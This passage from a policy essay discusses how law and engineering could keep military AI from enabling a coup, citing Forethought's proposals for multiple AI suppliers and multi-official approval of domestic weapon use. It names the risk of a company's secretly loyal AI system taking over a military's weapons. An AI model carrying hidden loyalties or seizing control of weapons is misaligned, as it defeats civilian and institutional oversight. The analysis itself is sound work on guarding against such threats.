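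Forethought also wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one company's secretly loyal system could not take over all of their weapons. But having several suppliers makes each one easier to replace, which would make it harder for a conscientious company to restrain the state. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's objections because he had other vendors. A law requiring every supplier to train its models to refuse the same illegal orders would reduce this problem. In January 2026, Hegseth instead instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

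Law could also make the powerful need people again. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Engineers could build weapons that act inside the country only with the approval of several officials, including some the president does not control. A president would then need those officials as earlier rulers needed their generals. Much depends on whether officials must approve the order itself or only help carry it out. American rules require more than one officer to launch a nuclear missile, but the president alone can order the launch.

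A president could try to have such controls removed, but he would need someone to rebuild the weapons, and the work might take long enough for others to notice. He could also prevent the controls from being built. Legislators would have the best chance of getting them while the armed forces still needed human soldiers and the government still needed taxes from human workers.
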